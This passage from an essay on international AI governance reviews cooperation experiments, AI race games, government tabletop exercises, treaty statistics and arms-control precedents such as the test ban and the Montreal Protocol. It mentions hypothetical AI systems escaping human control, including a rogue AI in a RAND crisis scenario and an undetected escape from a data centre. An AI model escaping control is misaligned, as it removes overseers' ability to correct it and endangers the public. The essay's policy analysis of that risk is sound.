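Behaviour changed where the theory predicted, between a range 10 chips wide and one 20 chips wide. Players facing the wider ranges still gave more than the predicted zero, mostly by buying the cheap chips. In a questionnaire, players who faced little uncertainty mostly said they had pledged in order to show what they would contribute, while those who faced more said they had mainly wanted to get others to contribute. A diplomat who reads ambitious promises as a sign of coming action could therefore be badly wrong when the danger point is unclear.

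The most discouraging result for AI is that narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20, the widest and narrowest of the three ranges beyond the dividing line, removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but did not save a single group. Nobody agrees on how capable an AI system has to be before it endangers everyone, or even on which ability to measure. METR's time horizons show how fast models are improving, but no one knows at which horizon a model could escape control. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both follow the subject closely, disagree sharply about whether runaway improvement is likely within three years. Better testing could narrow such disagreements considerably and still leave governments with uncertainty beyond the dividing line.

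Governments face another difficulty, because they disagree about the range itself. Every student knew the range and knew that any number within it was equally likely. It isn't clear how much this difference matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some experiments in which groups did better when they knew the probabilities than when they knew nothing about them, and others that found no significant difference.

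The theory also allows a more hopeful reading, because the dividing line depends on the stakes. It equals the loss each player faces divided by the net price of an expensive chip, which is the price minus the €0.05 that the buyer gets back. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the line would move to about 158 chips, and even the 100-to-200 version would give players a reason to cooperate. A disaster that threatened every country might therefore be frightening enough to make countries cooperate despite great uncertainty about where it begins. But restraint could also require a very large sacrifice, if a government believes that slowing down means losing to a rival for good. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test larger losses, and the argument fails for a government that doubts the danger is real.

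In the chip game, players who gave more could also make up for those who gave less. Preventing the release of a dangerous model is closer to a weakest-link good, where the outcome depends on whoever does the least, so knowing exactly where the danger lies would help only if the most careless developer took it seriously.

Even a vague danger seems to motivate people more than no danger. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none, though usually not enough to avert the danger. Climate diplomacy fits this pattern fairly well. Hurlstone, White and Newell point out in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* that the Paris Agreement contains two temperature goals, 2°C and 1.5°C, because nobody is sure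 where dangerous warming begins. Governments have pledged smaller cuts than either goal requires.

Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that early warnings will solve the problem, since they can be false, fail to appear, or come too late to act on. Where uncertainty remains large, they recommend enforcement like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. An agreed limit on AI capability would at least give governments a definite threshold to stay below, although the danger might begin before that threshold is reached.

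These experiments are good at showing cause and effect, because the experimenters changed one rule between versions and kept the others the same, but they can't show how much uncertainty a real AI agreement would survive. The players were students who could lose €15 and knew each other only by a letter on a screen. They played the real game once, after five practice rounds, and couldn't threaten anyone or offer side payments. Governments can do both. They also have advisers to work out where their interests lie, and voters, companies and armed forces that may want something else.

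### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

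Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version.

Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent, and 7 if it was 90 percent. So in the two riskier versions, both players would do much better if they both always chose Safe. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a cautious rival would win the whole prize at a small risk, and people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

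The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and those who disliked risk in a separate test were no more likely to choose Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own. When a player had just chosen Safe and the two players were level, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

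The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. The estimated association was also reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. The result is compatible with Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a laggard may gamble to catch up, but it is far from confirming it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their exploratory findings are associations and don't establish what caused a player's next move.

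They suggest that transparency, monitoring and credible commitments could stop unsafe behaviour from spreading. But in their own game, players raced even though they could see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk. No version of the experiment hid this information, so it can't show whether transparency helped or hurt. It does suggest that transparency isn't enough when a player who sees the other cheat can respond only by cheating too.

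The game also leaves out the main reason to govern AI internationally, which is that an AI disaster could hurt everyone. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won. The experiment did not compare people in a race with people working alone, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Researchers could build on the game to test institutions by adding an inspector, a fine or an agreed slowdown and seeing whether the cycle of unsafe moves stops.

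### Simulated crises

In a tabletop exercise, people take roles in an invented crisis and decide what to do. Unlike the students with their chips, they can bargain, bluff and propose things the organisers never thought of.

In *Intelligence Rising*, one of the longest-running AI games, players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured game the following year. Drawing on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, its three lead facilitators concluded in 2024 that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) likewise describes the games as supporting fears that runaway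 competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology.

An independent party questioned the facilitators in a structured way, which is better than relying on anecdotes. But the result is still the facilitators' judgement of what tended to happen, and it doesn't show how often players cooperated. The games also ended before today's AI agents existed, so players had to imagine abilities that companies now sell.

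RAND, an American research institute, runs the largest series. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. An earlier count by RAND's Rich Girven covered 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Each session lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. Players include policymakers, researchers and people from industry, and in the national security scenarios they play the US president's most senior security advisers.

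*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario most relevant to cooperation. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

Players' recommendations depended on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures.

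This fits the theory, in which a state that expects the race to settle everything has little reason to protect future cooperation. It also suggests that shared evidence about the risks could change policy, at least among people who haven't made up their minds. But Predd and colleagues' summary gives the reasons for each choice, not how many players made it. And because everyone advised the American president, any understanding with China was only a recommendation that no Chinese team had to accept.

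In another RAND scenario, players could not agree on who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over four runs, the right response depended on whether the attacker was China, terrorists or an AI out of human control, and that these responses were incompatible. For instance, retaliating against China would make it hard to ask for Chinese help against a rogue AI. The players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance. An incident channel might help in such a crisis if each government believed what the other told it.

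RAND's 2026 reports deal more with national preparation than with diplomacy. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) proposes closer monitoring of the spread of dangerous AI, better early warning of disease outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Its stated purpose is to prepare the American government, although other countries would benefit from the disease warnings if Washington shared them. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption and concentrates on the preparations governments would need before economic stability, public trust and technical control were threatened at the same time.

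*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers who had allies to consult. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players could pressure its developer, but that meant admitting a failure and damaging a company they had backed. In the second half, a rival released a model with the same abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone could download, so the pressure that had worked on the first developer was now useless.

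The officials thought they needed international cooperation, but the negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They were also unsure whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They spent much of their time deciding whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. An unclear danger point took away the players' reason to pay in the chip game, and here it slowed the officials down, even though they sat in the same room and served the same government.

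That finding is more useful than most because officials can check, outside the game, whether a government has agreed on what counts as an AI emergency. Shamir and colleagues' participants wanted agreed triggers, their own technical experts to assess models, and international arrangements that could start working quickly. These take time to set up, so they would have to exist before the crisis.

### Who plays, and who writes the script

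Exercises are much weaker evidence about how often governments would cooperate. Organisers choose the players, who tend to be people already interested in AI risk or national security. Nobody loses an election, a company or a war by deciding badly, and two hours leave little time for the disputes within governments that can delay a real agreement for months. Some of the conclusions also follow from the script. Players will talk about racing China if the script includes a Chinese crash programme, and they will find that open models are hard to control if one appears halfway through.

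*OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that AI companies have begun to rehearse for AI disasters and seem to be preparing for a political backlash against their products. Sean Lawson, who writes the newsletter *AI with Footnotes*, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that such scenarios repeat thirty years of warnings about cyberattacks. He says that in these scenarios catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics and Washington acts only afterwards. Journalists, he argues, then treat serious people's rehearsals for a disaster as evidence that it is coming.

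Lawson is right that a scenario can't show how likely its disaster is. This limit applies to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The report urges governments to act immediately on the grounds that the worst scenarios are increasingly plausible, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the exercise. The objection matters less for the European findings, because a government that can't independently assess a model has a problem even if the attack in the script never happens.

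Organisers of crisis exercises could learn more about cooperation by running them as experiments. They could repeat the same crisis many times with separate American and Chinese teams, provide an incident channel or a trusted inspector in half of the games, and count the agreements that the teams reach and keep.

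## What statistics on treaties show about speed and effect

Treaties show how governments behave when their decisions have real consequences. But researchers can't assign states to treaties at random, so they can only study what governments chose to sign and what happened afterwards.

### Whether treaties change what states do

The broadest evidence comes from *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with Poirier. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

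The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team made the results comparable by converting each one into a z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). If one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 20 percent, with a standard error of 10, and another finds a rise of 2 percent, with a standard error of 1, both have a z-statistic of 2. The pooled results therefore show how strong the evidence is that treaties moved outcomes in the intended direction, but not how large the effects were.

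Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect or, in some cases, worse results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) with less.

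The study compared four features meant to make states keep their commitments. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, perhaps because a country that breaks a trade deal by raising tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs.

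The title of the brief claims too much. States have made more than 250,000 treaties, and the brief acknowledges that many of those without a measurable effect may lack rigorous studies. But the published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of parties before the results were known.

The pooled results suggest that monitoring achieves little by itself, but sanctions still require somebody to detect the violation. *Information and International Agreements* (2010), which examines nearly 200 treaties, notes that a lack of information about how states perform is often a major barrier to cooperation. The result on transparency is limited evidence against AI inspections, because oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a government reports on itself to a committee, which is very different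 from letting foreign inspectors count its AI chips.

### States choose their treaties

The selection problem affects almost every statistic on treaties, because the states that join may be the ones that already do what the treaty requires. Suppose six of ten states already guard the weights of their AI models well, and only those six join a treaty that requires it. Every member complies and no outsider does, but the treaty has changed nothing. We would see this pattern if, as Scott Barrett suspects, states mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

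Political scientists have disagreed about how much of the apparent effect of treaties is due to selection. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that a treaty may attract states already inclined to comply instead of constraining the states that join. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that it can do both. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that newer studies have a further problem, because they may credit human rights treaties with improvements that were already under way.

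Selection could also explain part of the finding on enforcement. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton describes a long line of research suggesting that leaders who are unsure whether their country will comply avoid making demanding commitments, especially enforceable ones. Treaties with penalties may then do better partly because governments that were unsure they would comply never joined. An AI treaty with strict penalties could have a perfect record of compliance and still be useless if China or the United States stayed out.

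The bias can also work in the opposite direction, making a treaty look harmful even if it had no effect. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that some repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

### From the first talks to entry into force

Researchers know less about how long treaties take. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006) introduced a dataset of 170 negotiations in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* and wrote that systematic work on the subject was seriously lacking. Onderco and Vignoli (2025) still describe their study, *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, as the first comprehensive one on how states ratify disarmament treaties.

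The best available figures come from narrower collections. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, by the economists Moser and Rose, times 88 regional trade agreements from the announcement of talks to the announcement of a deal, and also lists the rounds of global talks under the GATT. Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, compiled how long governments spent negotiating various texts, mostly on intellectual property. The group's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* gives the dates of agreement and entry into force for 50 treaties. The table uses the treaties with usable dates and makes one correction, changing the landmine ban's entry into force from 2009 to 1999.

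| Stage | Agreements | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on regional trade agreements | 88 | 2.3 years (mean) | Wide |
| Completed rounds of GATT talks | 8 | 1.6 years | 4 months to 7.6 years |
| Talks on treaty texts, mostly intellectual property | 12 | About 2 years | 1 to 4 years |
| Agreement to entry into force, intellectual property | 24 | 3.6 years | Middle half: 2.6 to 5.3 years |
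| Agreement to entry into force, other subjects | 19 | 1.8 years | Middle half: 1.4 to 3 years |

The rows cover different agreements, so their sum is only a rough guide. Two years of talks and almost two more until entry into force make about four years. If governments opened talks on an AI treaty in January 2027 and kept to that schedule, the treaty would take effect around the end of 2030. Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field at about that time. The treaty would still need inspectors and test procedures.

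Even four years is too optimistic as an average for all attempts, because these collections mostly leave out the failures. Between 1980 and 2020, half of the trade negotiations started by Canada failed, as did 42 percent of those started by the United States. Signed treaties can fail as well. The Union of International Associations notes that only 43 of 53 inter-American treaties had entered into force by July 1984. Knowledge Ecology International lists a 1989 treaty on intellectual property in computer chips that was still not in force more than twenty years later.

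The recent record may also be worse than the historical one. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) finds that states still regularly try to make multilateral treaties, but the great powers can't agree on new binding rules.

### What shortens the wait

Talks with fewer parties tend to finish sooner. In Moser and Rose's main model, doubling the number of parties lowers the rate at which talks conclude by about 36 percent. Talks between countries in different regions conclude at about half the rate of talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner, while covering services as well as goods makes no clear difference. GATT rounds also generally took longer with more participants. The first round took 23 participants six months, while the Uruguay Round took 123 participants seven and a half years, though its agenda was also much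 larger and included intellectual property.

Who starts the process may also affect how long talks take. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and found that the length of talks depended on whether a state or a non-state actor made the first proposal.

Treaties with low ratification thresholds don't always enter into force sooner. The intellectual property treaties on Knowledge Ecology International's list typically needed only five ratifications, against 20 for the others, yet took about twice as long to enter into force. The UN climate convention got its required 50 ratifications in under two years, while a 1973 agreement on classifying the images in trademarks needed only five and took 12 years. A lower threshold can make a given treaty enter into force sooner, never later, but it can't make governments care about the subject.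 And an AI treaty that entered into force among five countries without frontier developers would not restrain the companies developing frontier AI.

Provisional application can let states apply a treaty without waiting for it to enter into force. The GATT never formally entered into force, but its members applied it from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. This shows that a provisional arrangement can govern most of world trade for decades if its members find it useful.

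National laws can also change before a treaty takes effect. Governments concluded two treaties on digital copyright in December 1996, and the US Congress passed a law to implement them in October 1998, more than three years before either entered into force. Hoffman and colleagues likewise found larger effects when researchers assessed treaties at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating may itself change how governments behave. If so, an AI treaty could do some good before it binds anyone. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties while making changes they had already decided on.

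### Ways out, and penalties nobody wrote down

Negotiators can encourage states to join a treaty by making it easier to leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons from earlier research: a withdrawal clause lets a state leave if other members quit or circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it from another member's sudden exit.

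Withdrawal terms vary widely. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while the Paris Agreement bars withdrawal for three years and then requires a year's notice. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. The most useful comparison is the set of notice periods for 86 agreements in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) proposes four months' notice for an AI treaty and places that at the 28th percentile of the set, so most of the agreements require longer notice. If METR's fastest trend continued, AI time horizons would roughly double in four months and grow tenfold in a year. Long notice would give the other parties time to react, but it would also hold the departing state to the treaty's limits while a non-member caught up.

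Finke also reviewed a group of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be achieved and the treaty could end. Their provisions on ending mainly cover a member that wants to leave early. Negotiators who wanted a limit on AI to last only until researchers had made the technology safe would have little precedent for writing that into a treaty.

States can also enforce an agreement in ways its text does not mention. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who has coded a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's collection, used a model to predict which agreements should contain penalties. Her case studies of agreements that lacked the predicted penalties showed that states could and did punish violators anyway. Two governments that deal with each other on many subjects may not need a formal penalty. This makes the comparison by Hoffman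 and colleagues less clear, because a treaty with no written enforcement provisions can still be enforced in practice.

### What governments gain and lose by staying informal

Governments that choose a declaration, a voluntary code or a regular forum over a treaty can skip ratification and easily revise the terms, which is attractive when the technology changes every few months.

Informal texts save time, but how much varies. Knowledge Ecology International compiled its data during a dispute over copyright exceptions for people with disabilities. The US government wanted a non-binding recommendation, arguing that a treaty would take very long to negotiate, ratify and implement. Supporters of a treaty replied that a recommendation could take almost as long. The group's examples partly support this. Trade ministers negotiated a declaration on patents and public health in nine months, but a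 World Health Organization (WHO) strategy on a similar subject took two years, and a development agenda at the UN's intellectual property agency took almost three. Half of the treaties on the same list took less than two years. Informal texts save the most time after negotiation, because they don't need ratification.

These cases are too few to support a general estimate of how much faster informal agreements are, and negotiators may choose informal agreements for subjects that were already easier or harder to negotiate. Disagreements do seem to persist even when an agreement isn't legally binding.

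An agreement that is adopted quickly may also change little. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examined how a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad affected policy in four rich countries. Eleven months after the code was adopted, most of the informed people interviewed said it had not directly led to significant policy changes, and the answers were strikingly similar after four years. To follow the code, rich countries had to limit something they benefited from, as they would to keep an informal promise to slow AI development. A voluntary format for warnings about AI incidents would require much less and could have more effect.

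According to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which draws on the WHO's tobacco treaty, binding agreements bring a governing body, a permanent secretariat and more credibility, and governments can cite them in court. The drawbacks are that negotiations may fail and any benefit takes a long time to arrive. Negotiators can shorten the delay by starting with a general treaty and adding protocols later. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) also observes that weak agreements often become more constraining over time. For AI, though, a limit that starts too weak may need tightening within months.

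### Two leading states and a handful of companies

A US-China deal on frontier AI would have fewer parties than most agreements behind these averages. Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties with more than two parties, so their discouraging result on security treaties doesn't cover the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. They also found tentative evidence that treaties work better when fewer countries negotiate them, and Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact.

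Talks between two parties should also be faster. In one version of Moser and Rose's model, they conclude at almost three times the rate of talks among more than two. But the countries in that sample wanted to trade with each other, and none feared that a partner would use the agreement to overtake it militarily. If Kravik is right that disagreement among the great powers is the main obstacle to new treaties, leaving out the smaller countries doesn't remove it.

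An agreement on frontier AI could be faster to implement because there are so few companies. Many environmental treaties require governments to change what thousands of factories or millions of farmers do, while a limit on frontier AI would initially apply to a few developers known to every government. None of the datasets isolates this advantage, so its size is a matter of judgement.

The statistics also can't show how very high stakes affect the speed of agreement. Fear of a catastrophe might lead two governments to agree in weeks on something that usually takes years, while the hope of lasting dominance might keep them from agreeing at all. States have made too few agreements under such pressure for anyone to calculate a meaningful average. Four years is still a sensible starting estimate for a broad AI treaty, and anyone who expects one much sooner should be able to explain what would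 speed it up. That estimate is probably too long for an understanding between two governments that needs no ratification, but the statistics don't provide a better one.

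## How fast states have agreed in the past

States have taken about four years on average to agree on a treaty, but the time has varied widely. Governments adopted a warning system for nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, but they are still negotiating part of a pandemic agreement seven years after Covid-19 appeared. The table covers eight attempts to deal with a dangerous technology or a shared danger.

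| Agreement | First proposal | Talks begin | Signed or adopted | In force | First working checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | December 1920 | November 1921 | February 1922 | August 1923 | No inspections |
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | March 1946 | June 1946 | Never | Never | None |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 | Early 1960s, on a few reactors |
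| Limited Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | May 1955; final round July 1963 | August 1963 | October 1963 | States' own monitoring |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1958 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1981 | January 1982 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1990, procedure for violations |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | May 1986 | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | No inspections |
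| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Late 2020 | February 2022 | May 2025, without its annex | Not yet | None |

How fast a case looks depends on when the count starts. The final talks on the test ban lasted ten days, but they came more than eight years after the first proposal. Of the eight cases, only the notification convention went from proposal to entry into force in under two years, and it doesn't limit anything. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often states succeed. They are more useful for seeing what sped up or slowed the talks.

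### Quick agreements and what they left out

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the IAEA's governing board decided to have experts draft two conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on emergency help. Experts from 62 states met on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted them on 26 September. The warning convention took effect a month later, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

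The disaster gave governments a reason to hurry, and the experts had earlier work to draw on. *International Atomic Energy Agency: Conventions on Nuclear Accidents* (2017), a reprint of the texts, notes that the agency had already produced guidelines on both subjects in 1983 and 1984. The duties were also light. States had to tell affected countries when, where and how an accident happened, and name a contact point that was always available, but they didn't have to close reactors or admit inspectors. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and others could apply it provisionally before they were bound.

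The *Los Angeles Times* (1986) reported that the conference rejected some governments' attempts to make the convention cover accidents with nuclear weapons and require states to report smaller accidents. The five nuclear powers separately declared that they would apply the convention voluntarily to all their nuclear activities. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

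This is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, and it suggests that officials could draft one in weeks. But other countries can detect the radiation from a nuclear accident, as Swedish monitoring stations did after Chernobyl, before Moscow had announced anything. If an AI system escaped control inside a company's data centre, neighbouring countries might have nothing to detect, so the channel would depend much more on honest reporting.

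The test ban also followed a visible disaster, but much more slowly. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It was almost twice as powerful as expected, and the fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Talks on ending nuclear tests began in May 1955, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, and negotiators then struggled for years with verification. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet territory.

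In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Arms Control Association reports that he called this feasible because it avoided the question of inspections. Three governments negotiated the treaty between 15 and 25 July, and it entered into force on 10 October. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* likewise attributes the success to the exclusion of underground tests.

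Fear may have helped too. The Cuban missile crisis had taken place only nine months before, and Finke recounts that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of it leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Still, the negotiators had already learned from years of argument which parts of a ban they could agree on.

However, testing continued underground. In 1988 six countries proposed extending the ban to all tests, but any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties. At a conference in January 1991 the United States made clear that it would block the change. An AI agreement could similarly cover only what outsiders can observe at first, such as very large data centres. This would be quicker to negotiate, but governments might never extend it.

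Five powers met in November 1921 to limit their battleships and other large warships, and signed the Washington Naval Treaty less than three months later. They needed no sudden disaster or inspectors to reach agreement. Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, points out that the naval race had continued for years after the First World War. It stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation also saw an advantage in limits, because they would make the American fleet less of a threat. Battleships were also easy to count, since they took years to build in large shipyards.

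Ratifying the Washington Naval Treaty took six times as long as negotiating it. The treaty text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) shows that the US Senate approved it in March 1922, but the governments didn't deposit their ratifications until 17 August 1923. The UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* says it entered into force that day. The 18-month delay did little harm when a battleship took years to build, but AI could change a great deal in that time.

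The treaty also left some classes of ship unrestricted, and the powers began a new race to build cruisers. They had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930. OpenAI's restriction on its Astra models had a similar effect.

### The ozone timetable

The Montreal Protocol was only partly the swift response to the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole that people often describe. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a research plan in 1977 and decided in 1981 to draft a convention, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). A working group first met in Stockholm in January 1982 and, according to UNEP's list of its sessions, met seven times in about three years.

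In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which required research and cooperation but set no limits on particular chemicals. The working group had not finished a protocol on CFCs, so the conference asked for the talks to continue and authorised another conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987" (UNEP, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, 1985). Governments had already set this target when British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole in May 1985. Governments met the target by adopting the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

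The ozone hole may have kept the talks from slipping or persuaded governments to accept larger cuts, though there is no way to test this. But governments already had a convention, a working group and a target date when the hole became known. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* argues that they could act immediately only because of the resolution they had passed in Vienna.

They could also see a way to manage without CFCs. The IISD history says that the protocol wouldn't have worked without alternatives, and that stable rules helped industry plan its research into them. A company that has to give up building a more capable AI model has no comparable substitute. It could sell older or narrower systems, but its competitors would be trying to surpass those.

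At first, the protocol only required industrialised countries to freeze their production and use of five CFCs and then halve them by 2000, while developing countries got ten extra years. Panels of scientists and engineers regularly reviewed the evidence, and in 1990 the members agreed to eliminate those chemicals by 2000. That year they also adopted an interim procedure for dealing with violations, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

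An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's design, with a loose first limit and a scientific panel to advise on tightening it. Ozone negotiators took three years to get from a 50 percent cut to a full phase-out. That was quick for an environmental treaty, but an AI treaty would have to tighten its limits at much shorter intervals.

### Where talks stalled or dragged on

The Baruch Plan is the most discouraging precedent, because the people behind it understood early how little time they had. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, told their government that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attack. Their thinking shaped an official report in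 March 1946, and Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new UN commission that June.

Baruch wanted an international agency with powers of control and inspection. He also insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator, according to the *New York Herald Tribune* report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. On 30 December the commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet Union also objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The US Department of Energy describes the plan as a "dead letter" by early 1947.

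Meanwhile the United States expanded its arsenal and the Soviet Union worked on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. The plan failed within months, mainly because the United States wanted enforcement that the Soviet Union couldn't block and the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its weapons, rather than because diplomacy was slow. China could raise the same objection to an American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead.

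President Eisenhower made a less ambitious proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. He wanted an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully, which would give them a reason to join. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, but inspections developed slowly. The agency's first guidelines on safeguards, the checks that nuclear material isn't going into weapons, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) stresses how much this changed later. The agency now carries out intrusive inspections, and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to it.

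Belfield takes this as encouragement to start small. But nearly a decade passed between the speech and even limited checks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that critics of an "IAEA for AI" commonly cite the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the speed of AI development. The objection about speed seems stronger against limits on the next generation of models than against an agency meant to last several decades.

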